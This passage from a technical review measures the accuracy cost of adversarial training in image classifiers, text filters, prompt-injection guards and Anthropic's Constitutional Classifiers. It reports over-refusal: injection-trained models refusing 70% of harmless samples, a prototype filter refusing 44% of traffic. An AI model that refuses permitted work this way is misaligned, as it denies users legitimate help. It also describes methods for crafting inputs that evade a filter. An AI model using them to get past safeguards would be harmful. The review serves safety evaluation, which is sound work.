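| CIFAR-10, 0.5 overall | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models depends heavily on which ordinary model is the baseline. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model scores 91.0% and the median one 82.6%, so using the median instead of the best nearly halves the gap. The top ordinary models have advantages unrelated to adversarial training, such as newer architectures, so a robust network of an older design would trail them even if adversarial training had not lowered its accuracy. Comparing it with an ordinary network of the same architecture removes most of this effect. On CIFAR-100, for instance,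 the most common match is an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which scores 80.75%, while the best ordinary model scores 96.08%.

The matched gap is relevant to a developer considering adversarial retraining of an existing classifier, while the gap to the best model is relevant to someone choosing between the best robust model and the best ordinary one. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model available in the year the robust model was published. This changed little, because the best CIFAR-10 result on the leaderboard dates from 2020 and the best ImageNet one from 2022.

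The most robust models are more accurate than average on clean images but less accurate than the best ordinary models. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 perturbation limit, the most robust model has 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model has 75.1% clean accuracy, 21 points below the best ordinary model.

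Bunzel counts only two models that beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the weaker attack and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. His detailed results include a third, which beat its baseline by 0.17 points.

### Problems with the matched baselines

For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related one. For example, Bunzel gives WideResNet-70-16, a very large network popular in robustness research, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34%. WideResNet-28-10 is also much smaller than WideResNet-70-16 but reaches 96.0%. The substitute figure is therefore probably too low, which makes the accuracy loss from adversarial training look smaller than it is.

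Two of the three models that beat their baselines had proxy baselines rather than exact matches. Among exact matches on the weaker CIFAR-10 track, the best robust model is 0.84 points below its baseline. The third model, on ImageNet, does have an exact match, but Bunzel used the original training recipes for ImageNet baselines even where improved ones exist, so a better-trained ordinary network might erase its 0.39-point lead.

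On CIFAR-100, the error seems to be in the opposite direction. *VanillaBench* puts the leading robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 figure appears to have been used by mistake. The same model is only 5.6 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which has 80.75% accuracy. The average gap of −17.5 points is therefore probably too large, and the −14.0 from exact matches is safer, although it covers only ten models.

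The baselines are also published figures, since Bunzel did not train ordinary networks himself, so a robust model and its baseline may differ in preprocessing, training time or data. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training data, which the ordinary baselines from architecture papers usually lacked, and this would again make the loss of accuracy look smaller. One wrong baseline figure made a robust model appear to beat its baseline by 21 points until Bunzel corrected it.

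The choice of models, on the other hand, may lead to an overestimate of the accuracy loss. Researchers submit models to a robustness leaderboard to score well under attack, so they may give up more clean accuracy than a developer with mostly ordinary traffic would.

### The same network before and after

Measuring a network before and after adversarial training avoids the baseline problem. Wang and colleagues report both figures for three image transformers, a newer type of network than the WideResNets, in their 2026 work on sparse fine-tuning. The "after" figures below are for standard adversarial training of all parameters, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

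| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Loss (points) | AutoAttack accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% | 11.2 | 41.2% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 83.1% | 11.4 | 40.5% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 72.0% | 15.3 | 35.9% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 64.1% | 22.0 | 22.6% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 80.9% | 58.8% | 22.1 | 14.9% |

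Before adversarial training, all of these networks had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the gain in robustness is large. But they lost more accuracy on clean images than the matched gaps in Bunzel's study. One reason may be that his sample includes the field's most heavily optimised models, while Wang and colleagues trained for 40 epochs (passes through the data) on a single consumer graphics card. The losses Wang and colleagues report may be closer to what a small team would see on a first attempt.

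Clean accuracy also depends on the training objective. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with Zhang and colleagues' TRADES method and with MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples. With MART, accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.3 points higher (44.7% compared with 41.4%), but clean accuracy was 10.3 points lower (75.9% compared with 86.2%).

In these experiments, adversarial training also made the network less accurate on poor-quality photographs. On a version of CIFAR-10 with severe artificial corruption and no attacker, ViT-B's accuracy was 77.0% before adversarial training and 69.6% after. On the corrupted version of TinyImageNet, it fell from 35.2% to 19.5%.

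### Stronger training attacks cost more

The weaker-attack track has the smallest gaps in Bunzel's table, but its models also differ from those on the other tracks. Wang and Liu (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, where they trained the same network, a ResNet-18, against both types of attack. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 87.8% when the attack had an overall limit of about 0.5 and 82.9% when it could change every value by 8/255. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 65.0% and 56.6%. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores about 93% on CIFAR-10, so training against the stronger attack roughly doubled the drop in clean accuracy on that dataset.

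Past a certain strength, a stronger training attack may reduce accuracy on ordinary data while adding almost no robustness. ReBAT, a method from 2023, treats adversarial training as a contest between the network and the attacker and tries to keep the two balanced. It can optionally strengthen the attack partway through training. Wang and Liu tested this step on CIFAR-10 by raising the training limit from 8/255 to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training updates). They kept the AutoAttack test at 8/255.

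| ReBAT training attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 throughout | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| 10/255 after the first learning-rate cut | 77.57% | 50.91% |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so after training with the stronger attack, the network correctly classified about 452 fewer clean images and 19 more attacked ones. The gain of 19 may be chance, because *Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, reports a spread of 0.2 to 0.4 points in AutoAttack accuracy across three runs of the same method on similar networks.

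The result also depends partly on when training stops. The table shows the checkpoint with the best accuracy under a separate, simpler attack. At the end of training, the loss in clean accuracy was 3.2 points and the gain in robust accuracy was 0.4. The network may also have become more robust to changes larger than 8/255, which this test would not detect. Still, developers have reason to set the training attack no stronger than the threat they expect, because accuracy on ordinary inputs can keep falling after robustness has levelled off.

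Papers in this field often rank methods by the plain average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, as Wang and Liu do in part. This gives the two equal weight, which suits few real classifiers. MMA, a 2020 method that uses smaller alterations for hard images, does badly on this measure, with 85.5% clean accuracy and 37.2% under attack, compared with 82.1% and 50.7% for ReBAT. But if only 1% of inputs are attacks, MMA classifies 85.0% of all inputs correctly and ReBAT 81.8%. ReBAT makes fewer mistakes overall only when attacks exceed about a fifth of all inputs. At the 1% level, an ordinary ResNet-18 would classify about 92% correctly even if every attack succeeded. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on successful attacks doing much more harm than ordinary mistakes.

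### What narrows the gap

Robust models have become more accurate. The average clean accuracy of the ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* rose from 60.3% for those published in 2020 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, it rose from 84.6% to 91.4%. The leaderboard has no models later than 2024, so results for newer models have to come from individual papers.

More training data can improve results, as the theory about small training sets would predict. Researchers now often produce extra training images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 experiments with between zero and 50 million generated images. The paper describes the amount of generated data as still important, and reports further gains in both clean and robust accuracy when the classifier also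 learns from the diffusion model's internal representations of images. It also notes that some competing methods lose clean accuracy in exchange for robustness even with generated data, so the extra images alone do not remove the trade-off.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 89.85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with its method and 50,000 generated images. That is 3.12 points above an earlier method but still about six points below the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary network of that architecture. With a million generated images, the method improved clean accuracy by 2.14 points on one network and 3.24 on another, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by less than 0.1 points on each. These results suggest that earlier methods gave up more clean accuracy than robustness required.

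Larger networks are also more accurate after adversarial training, but they are more accurate before it as well. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ViT-B, which has four times as many parameters as ViT-S, was about two points more accurate both before and after, so the two networks lost nearly the same amount of accuracy. Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 grew with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people as well.

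Better training objectives have brought smaller gains. Wang and colleagues' method in *Robust Alignment* beats ReBAT by 0.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points in AutoAttack accuracy, using the same small network. Both gains are small compared with a gap of about ten points.

Another approach combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one. MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the two networks' output probabilities. A robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS increases this difference before mixing, so the robust network dominates when it is confident and the ordinary network has more influence otherwise. *VanillaBench* reports that this method has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model on the main CIFAR-10 track, 4.27 points. Neither network needs further training, but both must run on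 every input.

### Adversarial examples that raised clean accuracy

In an older experiment, adversarial examples made an image classifier more accurate on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that adversarial training had reduced this accuracy because the network used the same internal settings for altered and unaltered images. Many image networks use batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its values using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Altered images have different statistics from unaltered ones, so when a batch contains both, the layer uses a mean and variance that suit neither.

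The AdvProp training method uses two sets of normalisation layers, one for unaltered images and one for adversarial ones. All the other parameters learn from both kinds of image. After training, the developer discards the normalisation layers for adversarial images. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then one of the strongest networks, by 0.7 percentage points.

AdvProp shows that adversarial examples do not inevitably damage what a network learns about ordinary images. However, Xie and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy, not to resist attacks, and the finished network uses settings fitted to unaltered images. It therefore doesn't show that a network can resist AutoAttack without losing accuracy on ordinary images. It does suggest that developers should check how training batches combine adversarial and ordinary examples before blaming the adversarial examples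 for lost accuracy.

### Losses concentrated in one class

All the figures so far are averages over classes, and an average can hide a severe loss in one class. *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy by class for a ResNet-18 after standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 93% for cars but 65% for cats. Under attack, the figures were 67% and 17%. A shortage of cat images can't explain the gap, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, and Xu and colleagues did not find such a disparity in ordinarily trained networks. The overall clean accuracy, typically about 83% for this kind of network, doesn't show that the classifier gets about a third of cats wrong.

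Later work has mostly studied the disparity under attack. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Benz and colleagues that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes, and another 2021 study that found the pattern to be systematic. These findings are weaker evidence about ordinary inputs, because a class can be easy to attack without being hard to recognise.

Several remedies adjust the training class by class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes how Xu and colleagues adjusted each class's weight in the loss, and the size of the alterations, according to how well the network did on that class. Other methods set a separate attack strength for each class or focus on the worst-performing class. These methods generally try to help the weak classes without losing much overall robustness.

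When a two-class filter loses accuracy in only one class, either its FNR or its FPR rises, and an improvement in the other class can offset most of the loss in overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless images. Before adversarial training, the filter misses 50 harmful images and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones. Afterwards, it misses 150 and wrongly flags 40. Accuracy falls from 92.5% to 90.5%, a small drop by the standards of this field, but the number of harmful images missed triples.

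## The measured cost in text classifiers and safety filters

Adversarial training has made some text classifiers more accurate on ordinary inputs and others less accurate. The difference seems to depend largely on where the adversarial examples come from. Training with tiny numerical changes inside a model has slightly improved benchmark scores, while training on attacks written by people made a filter of offensive messages flag more harmless text. For the filters that AI companies run on live traffic, the published figures show only how often a filter blocks something, not whether adversarial training made it less accurate.

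### Small changes to word embeddings

Embedding methods apply the PGD attack to word embeddings instead of pixels. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, did this while fine-tuning pretrained language models, which means continuing a general model's training on one particular task. For a text with embeddings $X$ and label $y$, the attack searches in $K$ steps for a small change $\delta$ that raises the loss. Ordinary PGD training learns only from the end point of this search. FreeLB learns from every point along the way:

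$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of changes that the attack can reach in $t$ steps. Taking the average is like using a training batch $K$ times larger. It adds almost no computation to PGD, because the attack already computes most of the necessary gradients.

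FreeLB raised scores on ordinary data. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, the overall test score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. Developers often turn these two models into text classifiers. The gains were uneven across tasks. BERT-base improved by only 0.1 points on SST-2, the GLUE task most like a filter, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

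The usual explanation for the gains is smoothing. Two inputs with nearly identical embeddings should almost always have the same label. Training the model to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each example makes it harder to fit accidental details of particular sentences. This should help most when examples are scarce, as they can be in fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large's score rose by more than three points on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement with 8,500 training examples, but by 0.4 on MNLI, which has 393,000. Tsipras and colleagues also found a gain in images when training sets were small.

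Zhu and colleagues also measured smoothness directly. For development examples that every model classified correctly, they searched for the largest increase in loss within a small distance of each example. The table gives the median increase next to each model's score on the task.

| Task | Loss increase, ordinary | Loss increase, PGD | Loss increase, FreeLB | Score, ordinary | Score, PGD | Score, FreeLB |
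|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| CoLA | 0.0006 | 0.0128 | 0.0001 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| MRPC | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

Zhu and colleagues consider these results consistent with the smoothing explanation, but smoother models did not always score higher. FreeLB gave the smoothest model on all three tasks but the best score on only two. On CoLA, PGD training made the model about 20 times less smooth than ordinary fine-tuning did, yet its score still improved. Smoothing probably explains part of the benefit, and some may come from the extra noise in training.

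None of this defends a filter against someone who words a message to evade it. Zhu and colleagues say they were studying how adversarial training affects generalization, not trying to produce real adversarial text. They call their adversary strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can alter embeddings in ways that no choice of words could. That is true of the direction of the changes but not of their size. In one check, they limited the change to 1% of the size of the input's embeddings. Replacing one word in a 20-word sentence with an unrelated word changes the embeddings by roughly 30%, if all the words have embeddings of similar length. A rewritten message is therefore far outside the region that the training covers. The gains on GLUE show that a text classifier can become smoother without losing accuracy, but they do not predict what happens when a developer adds a few thousand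 hand-written attacks to the training set.

### Offensive messages written by people

Dinan and colleagues directly measured how adversarial training affected their offensive-message filter's performance on ordinary comments. They added the adversarial messages to the original training data, about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. After each round, they tested the new classifier on 15,957 held-out Wikipedia comments, none of which had been written to fool a classifier.

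Dinan and colleagues also built a control, which many such studies lack. A second group of crowdworkers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. The researchers mixed each set of messages with harmless chat, nine harmless messages to each offensive one, and trained separate classifiers on the two mixtures. Comparing these classifiers shows how much of any loss comes from the messages being adversarial and how much comes from adding chat messages of any kind to the training data of a classifier for Wikipedia comments.

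The false positive rates in this table follow from the published precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of offensive comments caught), given that 9.9% of the test comments are offensive.

| Training data | F1 on Wikipedia comments | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.4 | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| plus 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
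| plus adversarial messages, round 1 | 81.3 | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| plus adversarial messages, rounds 1 and 2 | 78.9 | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| plus adversarial messages, rounds 1 to 3 | 78.0 | 13.9% | 3.8% |

F1 falls by 5.4 points after three rounds, and the control accounts for only 1.3 of them. Compared with the original classifier, the final one catches about 70 more of the roughly 1,580 offensive comments but wrongly flags about 320 more harmless ones. A developer who cares mainly about misses might call this an improvement.

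It may also be little more than a change of threshold. After training, Dinan and colleagues adjusted each classifier's final bias, which has the same effect as moving the threshold, to get the best F1 on validation data from the new task. For the last row of the table, that data was full of disguised insults, and the best threshold for catching those is presumably low. Dinan and colleagues don't report ROC curves or results at a matched FPR, so the table doesn't show whether adversarial training made the classifier worse at separating offensive comments from harmless ones. Comparing it with the control doesn't settle this either, because they tuned the control's threshold on a different validation set. They also don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, so the control's 1.3-point drop could be chance.

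The cost also depends on what counts as ordinary data. Dinan and colleagues ran the same classifiers on chat messages of the kind the control group wrote. The first batch has 100 offensive messages and 900 harmless ones, and the published rates convert to whole numbers of messages.

| Training data | Offensive messages missed (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 41 | 16 |
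| plus 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 14 | 11 |
| plus 3,000 adversarial messages | 8 | 34 |

These messages are closer to a chatbot's real traffic than Wikipedia comments are. Training on adversarial data cut the misses on them from 41 to 8, so a developer moving the classifier from Wikipedia to chat would see a large benefit. Training on ordinary messages brought most of the same benefit and also reduced false alarms, but it did not make the classifier robust. On adversarial test messages from all three rounds, the control scored an F1 of 41.8, compared with 67.6 for the adversarially trained classifier.

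*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) extended the idea from three rounds of collection to many small rounds on a different task, natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers wrote training sentences with no model to fool, with one fixed model, or with a model that the researchers kept updating. The adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones instead of supplementing them. This design suits a developer who has a fixed budget for new examples and must decide how to collect them. It is less informative for a developer who already has a large ordinary training set and plans to keep it, as Dinan and colleagues did.

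### Trigger words and harmless text

Guard models are classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. Some look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the language model will read. Training on such attacks can teach a guard a shortcut, such as treating a word that is common in attacks as proof of an attack. The guard then flags harmless text that contains the word. *Build it Break it Fix it* reduced one such shortcut, relying on profanity, because its adversarial messages contained almost none. But every collection of attacks has its own patterns, which a classifier could learn as new shortcuts.

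*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2, a small detector published by Meta, for three epochs on text from several sources, some of it with attacks inserted. On harmless Wikipedia text, the detector's false positive rate was 0% before fine-tuning and after the first epoch, 31% after the second, and 47% after the third. Over the same period, the detector also caught more of the attacks hidden in Wikipedia text. It had apparently learned to treat Wikipedia's style itself as a sign of an attack.

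The overall scores did not reveal this. F1 over all the sources rose from 0.934 after the first epoch to 0.941 after the third, and the FPR on every other source stayed at or below 3%. A developer who picked the version with the highest overall F1 would have picked the one that flags nearly half of all harmless Wikipedia passages. Training on attacks is not always adversarial training in the strict sense, since the classifier need not have missed those attacks before. But both kinds of training carry the same danger, and developers can notice it only by measuring false positives separately for each kind of ordinary text.

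Most other evidence on over-blocking compares finished products. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injections, with 113 prompts for each number of words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the FPR of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%. Each prompt accounts for 0.9 percentage points, so the gap between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 with three trigger words is a single prompt. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper proposes, and ShieldGemma, an existing guard, flagged none of the prompts. A classifier that never flags anything would also score 0%, so that score is only a good result if the guard also has a low FNR on real attacks.

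XSTest is a similar set for harmful-sounding words in general, with questions such as how to kill a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports an FPR of 4.8% on it for a guard trained on a different dataset, and cites this as evidence that the guard does not over-block. Whether 4.8% is low depends on how often such prompts turn up in practice. None of these figures shows what the same guard would have done without its adversarial training data.

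Language models trained to resist prompt injections have the same problem, and some of the rates are much higher. These models refuse or ignore suspicious text themselves, with no separate classifier. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless samples containing words like "ignore" and "override". Models trained with StruQ refused 70–71% of the samples, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. Models trained with SecAlign refused only 3–7% of the samples on general subjects but 45–65% of those about computer security, even though their training data included correctly labeled harmless security documents. These percentages are rough because there were so few samples, but the gap between 7% and 45% is large enough to take seriously.

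The obvious remedy is to add harmless examples with trigger words. *CAPTURE* (2025) does this with 339 harmless training prompts that a language model wrote around known trigger words. This may work well for the words and subjects in those prompts, but SecAlign suggests that a model can also respond by learning a narrower shortcut, in this case a trigger word plus a security topic.

Some shortcuts depend on a question's position in the prompt rather than on particular words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested which questions models answered correctly in prompts made of five harmless questions. Fine-tuning against attacks made the models increasingly neglect the later questions, plausibly because injected instructions tend to come after legitimate ones in the training data. A test set made only of trigger-word prompts would miss this failure.

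### Refusals on live traffic

The best-known figures from a filter in real use come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were trained on attacks as well as plain examples. A language model wrote harmful and harmless exchanges from a list of rules (the "constitution"). The researchers then varied these by translation, paraphrase and known styles of attack, and had another model generate new attacks. They also added large pools of harmless text to keep false positives down.

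Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in their prototype, and report that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They then rewrote the method, with a much longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and more varied training data. On the same range of weapons topics, the FPR on live traffic dropped to about 1.7%, and the new version also blocked more of a sample of the attacks that testers had used on the prototype. Those testers had never tried to beat the new version, so the comparison somewhat overstates its robustness. Even so, at least some of the prototype's 44% refusal rate cannot have been necessary for robustness.

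For a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues counted refusals on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, with and without the classifiers. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement called the rise not statistically significant, but some true rise is almost certain, because a filter on top of a model can only add refusals, apart from random variation in the model's own replies.

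An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of the effect on the users most likely to run into the filter. Sharma and colleagues mention that the rise was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions, so a chemistry student could have a much worse experience than the 0.38 figure suggests, just as the failure on Wikipedia text didn't show in the overall F1.

A refusal rate is close to an FPR but not identical, since some refusals are correct. If $b$ is the share of traffic that is truly harmful, a filter's flag rate is

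$$\text{flag rate} = b\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}.$$

To measure the FPR, someone has to read the flagged conversations and decide which were harmless. Without that step, we still know that the FPR cannot exceed the flag rate divided by $1-b$, where $b$, the share of conversations that are harmful, is tiny for requests about weapons. The flag rate can't be used to estimate the FNR, which depends on harmful conversations that the filter didn't flag. The change in refusals between a guarded and an unguarded model leaves out conversations that the filter blocked but the model would have refused anyway.

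The distinction between the share of all queries flagged and the FPR matters more as the rate gets lower. Cunningham and colleagues ran the successor system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a system normally scores traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries. If one query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the filter caught them all, a fifth of the flags would be correct and the FPR would be 0.04%.

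In the successor, the first of the two stages is a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Out of 100,000 exchanges, that is 5,500 escalations and 50 flags, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges went through without a refusal. A harmless exchange gets a refusal only if both stages object:

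$$\text{FPR}_{\text{system}} = \text{FPR}_1 \times \text{FPR}_2$$

where $\text{FPR}_2$ is the rate among the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. Misses behave differently. The second stage never checks a harmful exchange that the first stage lets through, so the system's FNR is at least as high as the first stage's. A test of the whole system should therefore check both stages for misses but only the final decision for false alarms.

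The 0.38% and 0.05% figures are hard to compare, although Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop. The first is a rise over an unguarded model for a filter that covered only chemical weapons, while the second is a flag rate on different traffic for a filter that covered a wider range of weapons. Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they rebuilt the older design to cover the wider range of topics and report refusals on live traffic for it and each newer design.

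| System | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

On these numbers, refusals fell by about a third between the older design and the final one. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, and only one vulnerability was found in it, which is too little data to show that it is more robust than they are. But all three newer designs did better than the older one on both refusals and robustness. Greater robustness need not bring more false alarms when the classifier gets better information, such as the user's question alongside the model's answer.

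These comparisons vary the filter's design and underlying model, so they can't isolate the cost of adversarial training. That would require changing only the attacks in the training data. Sharma and colleagues came closest in an experiment on data augmentation. They varied the training examples in more ways and measured the share of attacks caught, with the FPR held under fixed limits. The share generally rose. But the variations included translation and paraphrase as well as attack styles, so the attacks weren't the only thing that changed. The test positives were also attacks, so the results don't show whether the filter became worse at catching undisguised harmful requests. Ziegler and colleagues tested for this kind of loss in their injury filter by using ordinary story text to compare versions with and without adversarial training.

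## The injury-filter experiment and its finding of no cost

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, wanted to build a filter that would almost never fail, whatever text it received. They chose injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. They used the comparison on ordinary story text to check whether adversarial training had damaged the filter, and found no measurable damage. The significance of that finding depends on how demanding the training was.

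### The task and the filter

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, is given three sentences of a story and generates a fourth. The filter takes all four sentences, together called a snippet, and scores how likely the last one is to add an injury. If the score is above the threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. It stops after 100 attempts.

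A sentence counts as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an existing injury is worse than the reader would have expected. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death count too. This definition is broad enough that a passing mention of someone who died years ago can qualify.

The filter is a fine-tuned copy of DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained text model with 304 million parameters. Hired contractors labeled the 166,210 snippets in its original training set. About 10% of these were injurious, because Ziegler and colleagues had searched for passages likely to lead to violence (such as those with "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread"). During training, they treated "Unsure" labels as injurious to make the filter cautious, and repeated the injurious snippets up to five times to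 bring the two classes closer in size.

### Three rounds of attacks

They then collected adversarial snippets in three ways.

1. Contractors wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that showed the filter's score. They could submit a snippet once its score was below 0.05 and they believed it was injurious.
2. GPT-3, an older language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the snippets from the first round. The researchers kept only the paraphrases that the filter accepted as harmless, and sent those to human labellers.
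3. Contractors started from an ordinary injurious snippet and edited it until its score fell below 0.05. A tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top.

Each round produced a new classifier, which trained on that round's snippets and all the earlier ones.

| Classifier | Adversarial snippets added | Share labelled injurious | Adversarial share of the whole training set |
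|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | – | 0% |
| + manual | 1,492 | 46% | 0.9% |
| + paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 8.4% |
| + tool-assisted | 4,904 | 62% | 11.4% |

Ziegler and colleagues removed a random story snippet for every adversarial snippet they added, so all four classifiers trained on exactly 166,210 snippets. This prevents differences in the amount of data from confounding the comparison. It also makes the test harsher than what most developers would face, since they would normally keep all their ordinary data.

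The 11.4% figure understates the share of attacks among the positives. By the published label shares, roughly 6,400 of the 18,910 adversarial snippets were injurious, or about 30% of all the injurious snippets the last classifier trained on. Labellers did not mark the other two-thirds as injurious. Some of those were "Unsure", but many must have been harmless text that the filter had correctly accepted, so a large part of the "adversarial" data was adversarial only in origin. Such snippets may still have helped to prevent false alarms.

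### Thresholds set by the quality of the stories

To keep the filter from rejecting too many sentences, the researchers capped the loss in story quality rather than the FPR. Contractors compared pairs of sentences from the unfiltered generator and chose the better one, with ties counting as half a win. The researchers could then calculate, for any threshold, how often a sentence that the filter would accept beat an unfiltered one. A win rate of 50% means that filtering does not reduce quality. For each classifier, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the lower bound of the win rate's 95% confidence interval above 48%.

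The thresholds came out near 0.002. In other words, the filter rejects a sentence if it gives even a 0.2% probability of an injury.

In the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, the lead researcher, said he considered quality a better-motivated measure than the FPR. Quality is closer to what a user of a story generator would care about. By that measure, an extremely cautious filter also does little harm, because a story can continue in many equally good ways and the generator can draw another continuation after a false positive. Ziegler guessed that a task with less freedom would not allow such low thresholds without a real loss. A filter that blocks messages from people cannot draw a replacement, so an FPR of 25% would make it unusable.

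At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected about 30% of random snippets but 50–60% of the sentences the generator produced in operation. The second figure is higher because a violent scene may need dozens of draws before one passes, and every rejected draw counts toward the rate.

### Results on ordinary story text

The test used 100,033 fresh snippets, sampled without any preference for violent passages.

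| Classifier | Threshold | Quality (50% = unfiltered) | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | FPR (95% interval) | Estimated failure rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 49.3% | 2 | 25.5% (25.3–25.8%) | 0.0030% |
| + manual | 0.208% | 49.6% | 3 | 27.0% (26.7–27.3%) | 0.0049% |
| + paraphrases | 0.174% | 49.2% | 2 | 27.8% (27.5–28.1%) | 0.0034% |
| + tool-assisted | 0.18% | 49.4% | 2 | 24.5% (24.2–24.8%) | 0.0022% |

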